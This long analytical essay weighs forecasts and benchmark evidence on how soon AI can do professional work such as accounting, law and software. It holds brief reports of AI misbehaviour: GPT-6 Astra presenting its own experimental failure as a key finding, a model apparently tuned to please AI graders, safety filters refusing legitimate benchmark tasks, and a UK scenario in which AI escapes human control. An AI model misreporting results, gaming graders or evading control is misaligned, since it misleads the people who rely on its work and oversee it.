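The economists thought substantial progress in AI was more likely than not, but they expected growth to rise by only a tenth of a percentage point. Their most common explanation was that new technologies take time to spread. They noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably. Many also expected an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips to offset some of the gains.

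Even with rapid progress, they expect growth to stay below the 4.06 per cent that the United States averaged between 1951 and 1973. The fall in participation would be more unusual. Comparing the rapid scenario with the slow one, Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the decline by 2050, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. The rest comes mostly from ageing and other trends.

The medians don't show how uncertain economists were about the rapid scenario. For 2050, the typical economist gave a range of 1 to 7 per cent annual growth. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the long run came mostly from different beliefs about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less from beliefs about how quickly it would arrive.

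Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts but ended up with a sample of 121, and only two of the economists in it came from the group chosen for their prominence. The participating economists were younger and more often European than those invited, although reweighting the answers for experience and region changed the results little.

AI could also reach deployment at scale in all four professions by 2030 without contradicting the economists' forecasts of nearly normal growth. A tenth of the four professions' work is equivalent to about 517,000 full-time jobs, or 0.3 per cent of an American labour force of roughly 167 million. If these professionals each produce three times as much as the average worker, and AI adds this work to everything people already do, output would rise by about 0.9 per cent in total, or less than 0.2 percentage points a year over five years.

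### The expert panel and the dispute over its scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers helped to run the economists' survey, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by April and May 2026 experts had slightly raised their estimates of AI's importance since the previous summer. They most often compared its likely impact by 2040 to that of electricity.

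The panel's date for artificial general intelligence looks very late beside these expectations, but it is compatible with professional-level accounting by 2030 because the definition was demanding. The median expert thought it 80 per cent likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such intelligence existed, and in that case expected it in 2050. To qualify, a commercial system had to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI that did an ordinary accountant's work but failed as a negotiator would not qualify.

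LEAP's first survey used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios like those Karger and colleagues gave the economists. Critics objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. Besides the programming jobs, it required household robots that could load and unload a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected much less had no lower option, and the label "slow" could make a considerable advance look like the minimum.

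One of the LEAP report's authors replied, in a personal capacity, that participants only had to choose the closest match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. Some participants thought the slow scenario had already come true. This is a fair defence of the question, but it limits what the answers mean, because the 38.6 per cent that economists put on slow progress combines people who expected a capable assistant with people who expected almost no improvement.

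Critics also found a mistake in how the institute had presented the results. LEAP had asked what share of its members would choose each scenario in 2030, and the average expert's answer for the rapid one was 23 per cent. The institute reported this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. But a forecast that a candidate will win 55 per cent of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55 per cent chance of winning. The institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel. Karger and colleagues asked for probabilities, so this mistake does not affect their figures.

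### Five futures from the British government

*AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the UK Government Office for Science in June 2026, describes five futures that departments can use to test their policies, but assigns them no probabilities. It separates the use of AI from its effect on jobs, which an earlier set of scenarios had treated as a single uncertainty.

In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, laws, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Firms mainly use AI to produce more, and overall unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, an AI worker costs much less than a person, and firms automate many remote jobs from 2029. Only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones, and unemployment rises to recession levels.

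In two further scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028. Even in Slow Burn, accountancy is among the sectors that lose most junior work. In the last scenario, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks and escapes full human control.

None of the five scenarios combines very capable AI with little use of it. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that better AI leads to more use, though it admits that legal, organisational and cultural barriers could prevent this. A department that plans only with these scenarios could therefore be unprepared for a future in which AI can do most of an accountant's tasks in 2030 but most accounting firms still work much as they did in 2026.

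### Whether forecasts from before autumn 2026 still hold

The economists' survey closed in February 2026 and LEAP's update in May, well before METR's November reports on time horizons and on Anthropic. At least some of the forecasts of AI's abilities are now out of date. The median expert in LEAP's update predicted that the longest task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability on METR's tests would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

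Forecasters don't always fall behind so quickly. Epoch AI's review *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median predictions for that year were about right on two difficult tests, in mathematics and AI research, but about 13 points too low on computer use and 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. Longer-range predictions are less stable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that AI researchers' median date for human-level AI moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey.

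The slow scenario already looks outdated in programming. In that scenario, AI completes half of day-long freelance jobs by the end of 2030. Public models now complete half of METR's 27-hour tasks, although those tasks are tidier than real freelance jobs. Economists surveyed today would probably put less weight on slow progress and more on rapid progress.

This would change their economic forecasts less than one might expect. Even if they were certain of rapid progress, their answers imply that they would forecast growth of 3.3 per cent a year up to 2030 and labour-force participation of about 59 per cent. They expect gradual change mainly because they think firms will take time to use what AI can do, which test results don't measure.

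Opinion on the economic effects seems to have moved less. In June and July 2026, the median LEAP expert expected growth in advanced economies to reach 5 per cent in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The AI experts in the earlier survey had forecast 5.3 per cent for the United States. The two figures are only loosely comparable because the panels and countries differ.

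By September, economists expected some benefits sooner. The Tribune's *AI adoption set to accelerate* (2026) reports a World Economic Forum survey in which 69 per cent of chief economists expected meaningful productivity gains from AI within twelve months. They also expected such gains earlier than before in industries including agriculture, mining and construction.

The comparison with electricity may exaggerate the delay for office professions. Factories had to install new machinery and often rearrange their buildings, whereas an accounting firm can use a new model through the computers it already has. The firm still has to decide who checks the work, who is liable for mistakes and what its trainees should do. Economists face the same problem. *Robot economists' rise* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that AI has become very good at much of their research and analysis, well before the profession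 has worked out how to use and supervise it.

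## The view that deployment will take much longer

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect that once AI can do a kind of work, the economy will take decades to reorganise to use it. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is the best-known statement of this view. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity and the internet, which transformed working life only as fast as organisations could adapt. In a 2026 interview published by Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the change to take "decades, not months or years".

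Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, place their expectations for AI's effect on labour towards the aggressive end of the range among economists. They disagree with the confident forecasters about whether better models will bring deployment sooner. They think most of the delay comes from factors outside the model, so a law firm in 2030 could have an expert-level system on every desk and still give most of its work to people.

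### Four stages between a model and its effects

People who hold this view divide the path from a new AI method to its economic effect into four stages: invention, product development, adoption and reorganisation. Each stage moves at its own speed.

Invention means new methods, such as large language models. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that invention may be very fast, and they intend their argument to hold even if it is. METR's time horizons and disappointing new models therefore don't count for or against them. Evidence about use could count against them, such as a steep rise in the hours of work that AI does or in the finished output of firms that have it.

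Developers then have to build products. They can turn a language model into a translation service with little effort, but self-driving cars took more than two decades. AlphaZero learned to play chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with experience, but at each stage developers had to make them safe enough before collecting data in harder conditions. Data on professional work is also hard to collect. Much of what an accounting firm knows about its clients is not written down, and confidentiality limits what the firm can share with an AI company. Developers may have to repeat the learning process for each sector, and sometimes for each firm.

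Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use the product, and learning to use it takes time. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence of slow uptake. But use rose dramatically after GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically, which suggests that a developer can sometimes remove such a barrier with a single product change.

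Reorganisation is harder to speed up because many people have to act together. Firms have to change who does what, and legislators and professional bodies may have to change the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor give air traffic control as an example of how badly this can go. It still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it.

Deployment should be slowest where mistakes do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software to predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a child will be maltreated. Most used statistical techniques that were decades old. This shows that institutions were very slow to adopt complex models, but safety may not always have been the reason, since a simple formula may have predicted almost as well.

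A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why caution can be reasonable. The software company Epic found it accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. That input improved the tool's test results but didn't help in practice, because those doctors already suspected sepsis.

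### The precedent of the electric factory

Economists who expect a long delay usually point to the electrification of factories. The economic historian Paul David found that the productivity benefits took nearly forty years to appear after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. A steam-powered factory drove its machines from one engine through shafts and belts. Many owners at first just replaced the engine with an electric motor and gained little.

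The large gains came when owners redesigned the whole factory around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. Owners had to experiment to find out what worked. An accounting firm that gives its staff an AI model but keeps the same teams, deadlines and layers of review is at the same stage as an owner who replaced only the engine. It may save some hours on each file but still be unable to take on many more clients.

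If AI followed the same timetable, starting with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, its full effect on productivity would arrive around 2062. But David's forty years measure the delay before electricity showed up in national productivity figures, and electric motors were widely used well before then. The precedent is therefore better evidence that AI will be slow to raise productivity than that people will be slow to use it.

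A single episode, electrification, is also weak evidence for a timetable. The American economist Paul Krugman thinks it is a good precedent but gives equal weight to two others. The productivity boom after the Second World War did not depend on radical new technologies, and the boom that information technology brought in the 1990s and 2000s ended disappointingly early. Even after a long wait, then, AI may not bring a surge like the one that followed the redesign of factories.

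### How much people use AI at work

Generative AI can appear widely adopted or barely adopted, depending on how use is measured. A survey discussed in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay found that 40 per cent of American adults used it in August 2024. Most of them used it infrequently, so it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Working hours are the better guide to deployment at scale. However, the survey measured the time people spent using AI, while the threshold of a tenth applies to the work AI does for them.

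On a rough calculation, use would have to grow by about 18 per cent a year from the top of the 2024 range, or 60 per cent a year from the bottom, to reach a tenth of working hours by the end of 2030. A popular technology can easily grow at either rate, so low use in 2024 is weak evidence that AI will miss the threshold in 2030. The survey also predates most of the agents that professionals can now use.

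Some occupations use AI far more than others. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that more than 70 per cent of software developers reported using AI every day in 2026. In medicine, an American Medical Association survey found that a majority of doctors used AI, but this included having it transcribe dictated notes. Most doctors could therefore use AI while it does almost none of their medical reasoning. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

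Companies also announce plans well before they have working systems. J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, asks companies preparing layoffs because of AI whether they have a mature, vetted application ready to do the work. He says that nine times out of ten they have not even started. Microsoft is a leading seller of AI, yet its chief executive, Satya Nadella, described a "model overhang" in *Looking Ahead to 2026*, meaning that AI's abilities grow faster than people's capacity to use them.

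### Why faster coding has not meant as much more software

Programming is a good test of the argument because programmers took up AI early and few regulations limit how they use it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) made it the centre of their case in June, in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. They divide the work into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering something the team is accountable for. AI has greatly shortened the execution, but people still have to settle what the customer needs, check the result, and understand the system well enough to do both.

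How much this matters depends on what share of the work is automated. Studies from before coding agents arrived estimated that developers spent anywhere from 9 to 61 per cent of their time coding. If coding took no time and everything else took as long as before, output would rise by 10 per cent at the low estimate and 156 per cent at the high one. The same calculation applies to the 1,000-hour audit described earlier. If preparing the file takes 600 hours, and planning, questioning directors and review take 400, a model that prepared the file instantly would let the same staff complete two and a half times as many audits, which is the most that faster preparation could achieve.

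*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured this effect among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, because apparent non-adopters in the same year might have been using AI privately. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

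| Stage of production | Output with all three generations of tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, thus rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by treating each stage as a combination of what the previous stage produced and new human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both matter equally, their model gives this formula for one stage, where C is the amount of code and H the human effort, each compared with its earlier level:

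output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity, since 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent. If code rises tenfold, output rises by 26 per cent, and an unlimited supply of code would not raise it noticeably further. The equal weights are only an illustration, but output has a ceiling whatever the weights, as long as human effort stays fixed and remains necessary.

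Counting releases may understate the gain, because a team can produce more by putting more into each version without releasing more often. Activity on GitHub also doesn't show how much people use new software, so Demirer and colleagues looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new applications had grown since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new applications in the three months after release had not increased in any. Either many of the additional applications were poor, or users had not found them yet. The study does not cover software that companies build for themselves, where the gains could be larger.

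### One company that doubled its code changes

He and colleagues used one company's internal records to study 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The company, which sells software to other businesses, placed no limit on what its developers could spend on AI tools, so its results are probably better than average.

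It reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The order itself had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, kept rising with experience, and doubled after about nine months. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not meeting the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

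AI probably did not cause the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, they attributed a 46 per cent rise to AI at the level of use reached in April 2026. The rest coincided with company-wide changes, some of which AI may also have caused.

As the amount of code increased, each reviewer's load roughly doubled, because the company handled 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of pull requests on which a person left a written comment also fell, from about 39 to 21 per cent.

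Quality did not visibly suffer. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. But these measures are coarse and would miss a fault discovered a year later.

This is the best evidence in either study against a very long delay, because an established company changed how it worked in less than a year. It is less encouraging for the licensed professions. The software company could decide for itself to let AI replace human reviewers, but an audit partner who approved twice as many files and questioned half as many would have to justify that to a regulator.

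### Whether AI could shorten the delay

The rapid uptake of AI by the public is weak evidence about how quickly it will be deployed in professional work. Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the old timetables no longer apply because more than a billion people have taken up AI within four years of ChatGPT's release. But people can try a chatbot for free, and most of the American adults who had used one by August 2024 did so infrequently. Adults took up generative AI faster than the personal computer (40 per cent within two years, compared with 20 per cent within three), but a computer cost far more and its early owners may have used it for many more hours.

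A better reply is that software, unlike electricity, needs no new factories. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI has probably spread slightly faster because new models are available instantly. They are right that electrification was slow mainly because work had to be reorganised, which AI also requires, but the speed-up looks more than slight for work that people already do on computers. The company in He and colleagues' study reorganised its reviews within months.

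Agents might also do much of the integration themselves. At the same company, AI took over much of the checking as well as the writing, which counts against the claim that better models cannot shorten the delivery stage. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) goes further and argues that developers can automate any remaining task by paying people to be recorded doing it and training AI on the recordings. On that view, the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything that people can do.

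So far, though, people do much of the integrating. OpenAI sends its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere fit AI into their business. In May 2026 Google announced that agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues (2026) pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had not disclosed how many attempts it took to write the prompt. They also accepted the mounting evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain tasks without getting stuck.

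According to a comment in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Coding agents are the closest thing to such an assistant in these studies, but developers needed about nine months with them to double their output.

His other exception is AI that improves itself. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the "normal technology" framework unless and until such a discontinuity occurs, and explained why he was not losing sleep over the prospect. METR later found that AI has speeded up research at Anthropic, which makes the exception less remote. But research belongs to the invention stage, the only one that the argument already allows to go fast. To undermine the forecast, self-improving AI would also have to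 speed up adoption and reorganisation, and a law that requires a human signature applies however capable the system is. Legislators can change such laws. Narayanan and Kapoor want society to keep people accountable, so their forecast depends partly on whether others take their advice.

New firms could avoid much of the reorganisation by building their work around AI from the start. He and colleagues found a similar pattern on a small scale in software, where adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in collections of code created since 2022, compared with a statistically uncertain 12 per cent in older ones. Newer code also tends to use more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference. Investors are already buying accounting firms and dental practices to rebuild them around AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it is too early to tell whether this will work.

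A new firm still needs customers, and the app marketplaces show that supply can grow without them. A new accounting firm would also need insurance and a licensed person to sign its audits. It could compete soonest in bookkeeping and simple tax returns, where clients can compare prices and switch fairly easily. Company audits would be harder to win because shareholders and lenders also have to trust whoever signs the audit opinion.

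## Whether models can complete whole professional assignments

In autumn 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67 per cent on the Vals index, which combines finance, coding, legal and tax tasks, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. It scored 12 per cent on GDPx, which covers finance, law and nine other fields, and nearly every model scored zero on the finance and legal parts. Both results can be right, because the tests differ in how much information they give the model, how they score partly correct work, and which tasks they include.

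### Supplying the facts or leaving the model to find them

OpenAI released GDPval, the best-known test of professional work, in September 2025. It consists of well-specified tasks from 44 occupations, and graders compare a model's work with a professional's. By December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had beaten or tied with professionals 70.9 per cent of the time, as Buntz (2025) reports in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*.

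According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, critics at SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, object that each GDPval prompt contains every detail the model needs. The MIT FutureTech study had the same limitation.

SemiAnalysis released GDPx in November 2026 as a harder alternative. One of its tasks is set in a fictional private equity deal, in which a fund buys about 62 per cent of a snack company for $880 million. The model has to find what it needs among about 2,000 files, much as a junior associate would. The default time limit is eight hours.

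Artificial Analysis, another company that tests AI models, took a similar approach in June with AA-Briefcase. It built projects that would take people several weeks and scattered the information across thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3 per cent of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half the criteria.

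Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable documents. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but overlooked details that can be found only by putting several sources together. In an audit, for example, a model might miss a loan that appears in a letter from the bank but in none of the company's ledgers. A partner who read only the resulting file would have no reason to doubt that it was complete.

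Anthropic has replaced Fable 5 twice since June, so the 3 per cent figure is probably out of date. In September, Fable 5.1 had a rating of 1662 on AA-Briefcase and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 1562, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*. These ratings rank the models but don't show how many assignments either one completed in full.

### Who grades the work, and what counts as success

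GDPval compares a model's work with a professional's, so a model's report can be judged better and still contain an error that would make a client send it back. Under30CEO reports that human experts agreed with each other on only 71 per cent of a sample of GDPval judgments. Random disagreement largely cancels out over many tasks, but this much disagreement suggests that experienced professionals have different ideas of good work.

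*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to measuring "professional level" as meant here. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as product design, game development, data analysis and scientific writing, and judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

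This is the best evidence for the confident view in any of these tests, because the projects are whole assignments that clients paid for and the success rate rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. The main reservation is that a freelance project usually comes with a brief and the necessary files, whereas a company's auditors have to find out for themselves what the directors left out.

Other tests give partial credit. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a set of 122 multi-step assignments. Fable's score covers only 113 of them, because the leaderboard excluded nine in which a fallback model was used. OpenAI has also built an internal successor to GDPval, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design.

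SemiAnalysis grades the finance and legal tasks in GDPx as all-or-nothing by default. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3 per cent and Fable 5.2 had 16.4 per cent (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). The leading score had risen by about seven points in under four weeks because both companies had released new models.

| Test and date of launch | What the model receives | What counts as success | Leading result |
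|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, September 2025 | All the necessary facts | Work at least as good as a professional's | 70.9% (GPT-5.2, December 2025) |
| GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal successor | Longer projects in consulting, finance and design | OpenAI's own scoring | GPT-6.2 Astra 6.2 points above GPT-6 Astra (November 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index, October 2025 | A real freelance project | A reasonable client would accept it | 41.3% (Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
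| AA-Briefcase, June 2026 | Thousands of scattered files | Every criterion met | 3% (Fable 5, June 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | An assignment of several steps | Partial credit | GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points above Fable 5.2 (November 2026) |
| GDPx, November 2026 | A simulated workplace | All-or-nothing in finance and law | 19.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks, October 2026 | What a new employee would get | Share of the employer's criteria met | 65% (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) |

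Scores also depend on the grader, especially when it is another AI model. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will score highly, which may not be what the user wanted. He says most user feedback has been negative. Kan and colleagues also find OpenAI's new models unpleasant to work with, but they think the GDPx ranking is right and that few users set problems hard enough to reveal the difference.

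### Why nearly correct work often fails

Suppose an assignment has 20 criteria and a model meets each one 97 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that it meets all 20 is 0.97²⁰, or 54 per cent. The model would therefore score 97 per cent on average with partial credit, but 54 per cent if only flawless work counted.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all 20 |
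|---|---|
| 84% | 3% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 90% |

The score of 3 per cent on AA-Briefcase is therefore compatible with a model that meets most of the criteria. On the Remote Labor Index, the share of acceptable results rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent. On the same assumptions, that would take an improvement of only 13 points on each criterion, from 83 to 96 per cent.

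Whether progress looks gradual (a "rising tide") or sudden (a "crashing wave") depends partly on how the work is scored. Under partial credit, an improvement from 90 to 99 per cent of points correct looks like the gradual progress that Mertens and colleagues found. A client who needs every point to be right would see the success rate jump from 12 to 82 per cent. Professional work uses both standards. A memo with one weak paragraph is still useful, whereas a tax return with one wrong figure may be worthless until somebody finds the error.

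Errors in real work are rarely independent, which can raise the share of assignments a model completes without error. A model that misunderstands the client's business will get many things wrong in that file and few in others. If every failed assignment missed ten of the 20 criteria, an average score of 97 per cent would mean that only 6 per cent of assignments failed. A model can also check and correct its own work, which the simple multiplication ignores.

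### Choosing tasks that models fail

The low scores on GDPx also reflect how SemiAnalysis chose the tasks. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) wanted a test that left room for future models to improve, and they chose fields where they expect the most capable AI to be worth the most money. They explain in *GDPx* that writing a finance task that current models solve less than 20 per cent of the time requires expertise, because the task has to be hard for the right reasons.

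The scores of zero in finance and law show that some demanding work was still beyond every model in early November, but they don't show how common such work is. If a model could complete 60 of a law firm's 100 assignments, a researcher who tested it only on the other 40 would report a score of zero. Safety filters caused some of the low scores in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment by stopping some models from attempting the tasks.

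High scores on the Vals index and GDPval probably overstate what a model could do with a client's unsorted files, because developers sometimes train models for particular tests and test designers prefer work that is easy to grade. Scores on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, fall between those on the high-scoring and low-scoring tests. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives 53.9 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 51.4 per cent for Fable 5.2.

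### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff

Employers can avoid some of these problems by testing AI on their own work. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tested models on his own work in early 2026 and described the results in *How close is AI to taking my job*. The models failed all his tasks, although he predicted that this would change by the end of the decade.

Epoch AI then ran a larger test, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and experiment design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would have. It got one attempt and no human help.

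Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met about 65 per cent of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count this as failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. They also warn that the score doesn't mean AI is 65 per cent of the way to automation, because the criteria it met may have been the easier ones.

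In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This error is worse than producing no report, because a reader who saw only the report could easily have believed the finding. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style but still produced a chart too crowded to read, while a human designer made a clean, simple one.

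Hong and colleagues removed the task of making a basic chart from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work, a small example of how deployment begins. Removing the task also means that the test understates progress.

In November Epoch AI tested six models again, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its general index of AI ability. None met the standard for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. A handful of tasks from one research organisation can't represent the professions, but the standard is the right one because an actual employer requires it before using the work.

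More favourable accounts come from people who have watched a model carry out one large project. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, tried Fable 5.2 before its release and describes the results in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published on One Useful Thing. He told it to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments are planning. It then read public agendas from 201 city and county governments and produced the first issues.

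Anthropic reports a longer project, in which Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days and built a working operating system. Such cases show that a model can sometimes finish very large assignments, but not how often, because people publish the successes. Mollick himself still finds important areas where the model falls well behind human experts.

### Best results and consistent results

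A professional also has to get ordinary things right every time. Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. This is a practical problem for anyone who works from scanned invoices or medical images. But the models would score higher than 86 per cent on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong.

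Artificial Analysis found a similar weakness in work with real spreadsheets and reports. One of its questions is how much California's Medicaid programme, which pays for poorer people's healthcare, spends on medical transport. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of such questions correctly on all five attempts. Its success rate on a single attempt therefore lies between 62.5 per cent and 91 per cent, the rate it would have if every question were equally hard (0.91⁵ is about 0.62). An accountant who gets one correct answer from such a model has learned little about whether it will be right next time.

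### Task lengths inside AI companies

AI companies have data that outside testers lack on how often agents succeed at the tasks staff actually give them. OpenAI groups the tasks its researchers give agents by how long each would take a person. In September, it used an AI system to judge whether each attempt had succeeded, and it left out unclear cases.

At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, double the March rate, and their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of requests to monitor model training, 58 per cent of analytical work and 25 per cent of requests to write software for running models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

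In the September report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI also says that researchers intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so such a system evidently still needs supervision on tasks that fit within a working day.

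Ramez Naam uses these figures in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that METR's time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He estimates that agents are 80 per cent reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which has published a similar chart. Estimates based on general test scores and METR's tasks are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam's comparison already favours the agents, because he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He also says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply.

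METR had expected a gap. Its task lengths reflect how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and it estimated that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges this, and also that *AI 2027* had warned that real tasks might differ from test tasks, but he argues that a 33-fold gap is far larger than METR's upper estimate of ten.

The gap looks smaller at a 50 per cent success rate. If typical tasks in OpenAI's two ranges take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the success rates of 46 and 35 per cent imply a 50 per cent success rate on tasks of a little over two hours. METR's highest figure for public models is 27 hours, about twelve times as long, which is close to the difference METR expected between specialists and general programmers. The 80 per cent estimate is less reliable because it depends on very short tasks, where an unclear request or a broken tool can cause failure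 however capable the agent is.

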